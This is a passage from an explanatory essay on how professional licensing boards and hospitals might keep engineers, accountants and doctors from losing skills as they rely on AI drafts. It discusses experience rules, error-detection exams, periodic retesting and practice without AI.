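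The examinations adapted by no longer testing arithmetic but still testing reasoning. Engineering candidates may use only calculators from an approved list, and the civil engineering examination gives them eight hours for 80 questions. At six minutes each, the questions have to be small enough to solve without design software, like the hand check that would have exposed the error at Sleipner. The CPA examination began to allow calculators in 1994 and now provides a spreadsheet. Medicine dropped more than arithmetic in 2021, when it ended the part of its national licensing examination in which students examined actors playing patients, and left medical schools to test that skill.

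In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

His example is reassuring only where the new tool can handle its own failures. People don't need to be good at long division to check a calculator, because calculators are almost never wrong. AI drafts do contain errors, and to find them the signer needs the same skills that are no longer needed to produce the draft. The closest parallel with the slide rule is the habit of estimating, which engineers had to practice when they used slide rules and still needed after they stopped.

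### What boards could require

By late 2026, no licensing board in the three professions seems to have changed its experience rules, examinations or retesting to keep AI from eroding skills. None of the ten motions that NCEES's licensure committee put to the August 2026 meeting addresses this. Some of the existing rules would be easy to adapt.

Boards could start with what counts as experience. Suppose one junior engineer spends four years sizing beams and having her supervisor correct her mistakes, while another spends four years sending AI drafts to his supervisor. Under Washington's rule, the second should struggle to show independent judgement, and in Iowa an interview with his supervisor could reveal the difference. NCEES credits only work "of an engineering nature", according to its *Work experience FAQs*, and does not say whether prompting an AI system qualifies. One of the ten motions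 would require applicants to show that a sales job required engineering principles and that they used them, and a board could ask the same of work done with AI.

In 2025, NCEES adopted a new format for reporting experience, in which applicants describe their work by competency as well as by job. The draft version for surveyors also includes an instruction to explain any competency in which they have no experience. A similar instruction for engineers would require applicants to disclose if they had always left load calculations to a machine.

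Examinations could test candidates on finding errors in machine-made work. A candidate might receive 20 short designs, eight of them faulty, and lose marks for missing a fault or rejecting a sound design, so flagging everything would not earn a pass. An NCEES committee is working on question formats it calls "alternative item types" (NCEES (2026)), which could suit such a test, though nothing suggests that the committee has AI in mind. The test would show whether candidates can recognise a fault when they expect one, but not whether they stay alert when only one draft in a thousand is wrong. An employer can measure that alertness better by planting errors in ordinary work.

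Most professionals never face another test after they get their licence. NCEES's model rules require engineers to keep learning, but they can do so by attending seminars, without showing that they can still design a beam. People who read cervical smears are an exception. Every year, federal rules require each of them to examine ten test slides in two hours and score at least 90 per cent. Those who fail twice must take more training, and someone else must recheck their slides until they pass. An engineering board could set a similar test for people who seal AI-made designs, but it would be much harder to write because engineers' work varies far more than cervical smears do.

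The remaining option is to require practice without AI. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to work through cases regularly without it, much as the Federal Aviation Administration advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand. After the Polish study, experts also called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. Hospitals are adding their own safeguards to preserve doctors' skills (Diaz 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*).

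Unaided practice could harm patients if the AI works. In one randomised trial cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If that held everywhere, a doctor who turned off the AI for 100 patients would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of them. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, so practising without it would not have harmed their patients. A radiologist can avoid the problem by reading a scan alone and then turning on the AI before she signs. Engineers and accountants can practise on finished projects, where a mistake wastes only the time it takes to find it.
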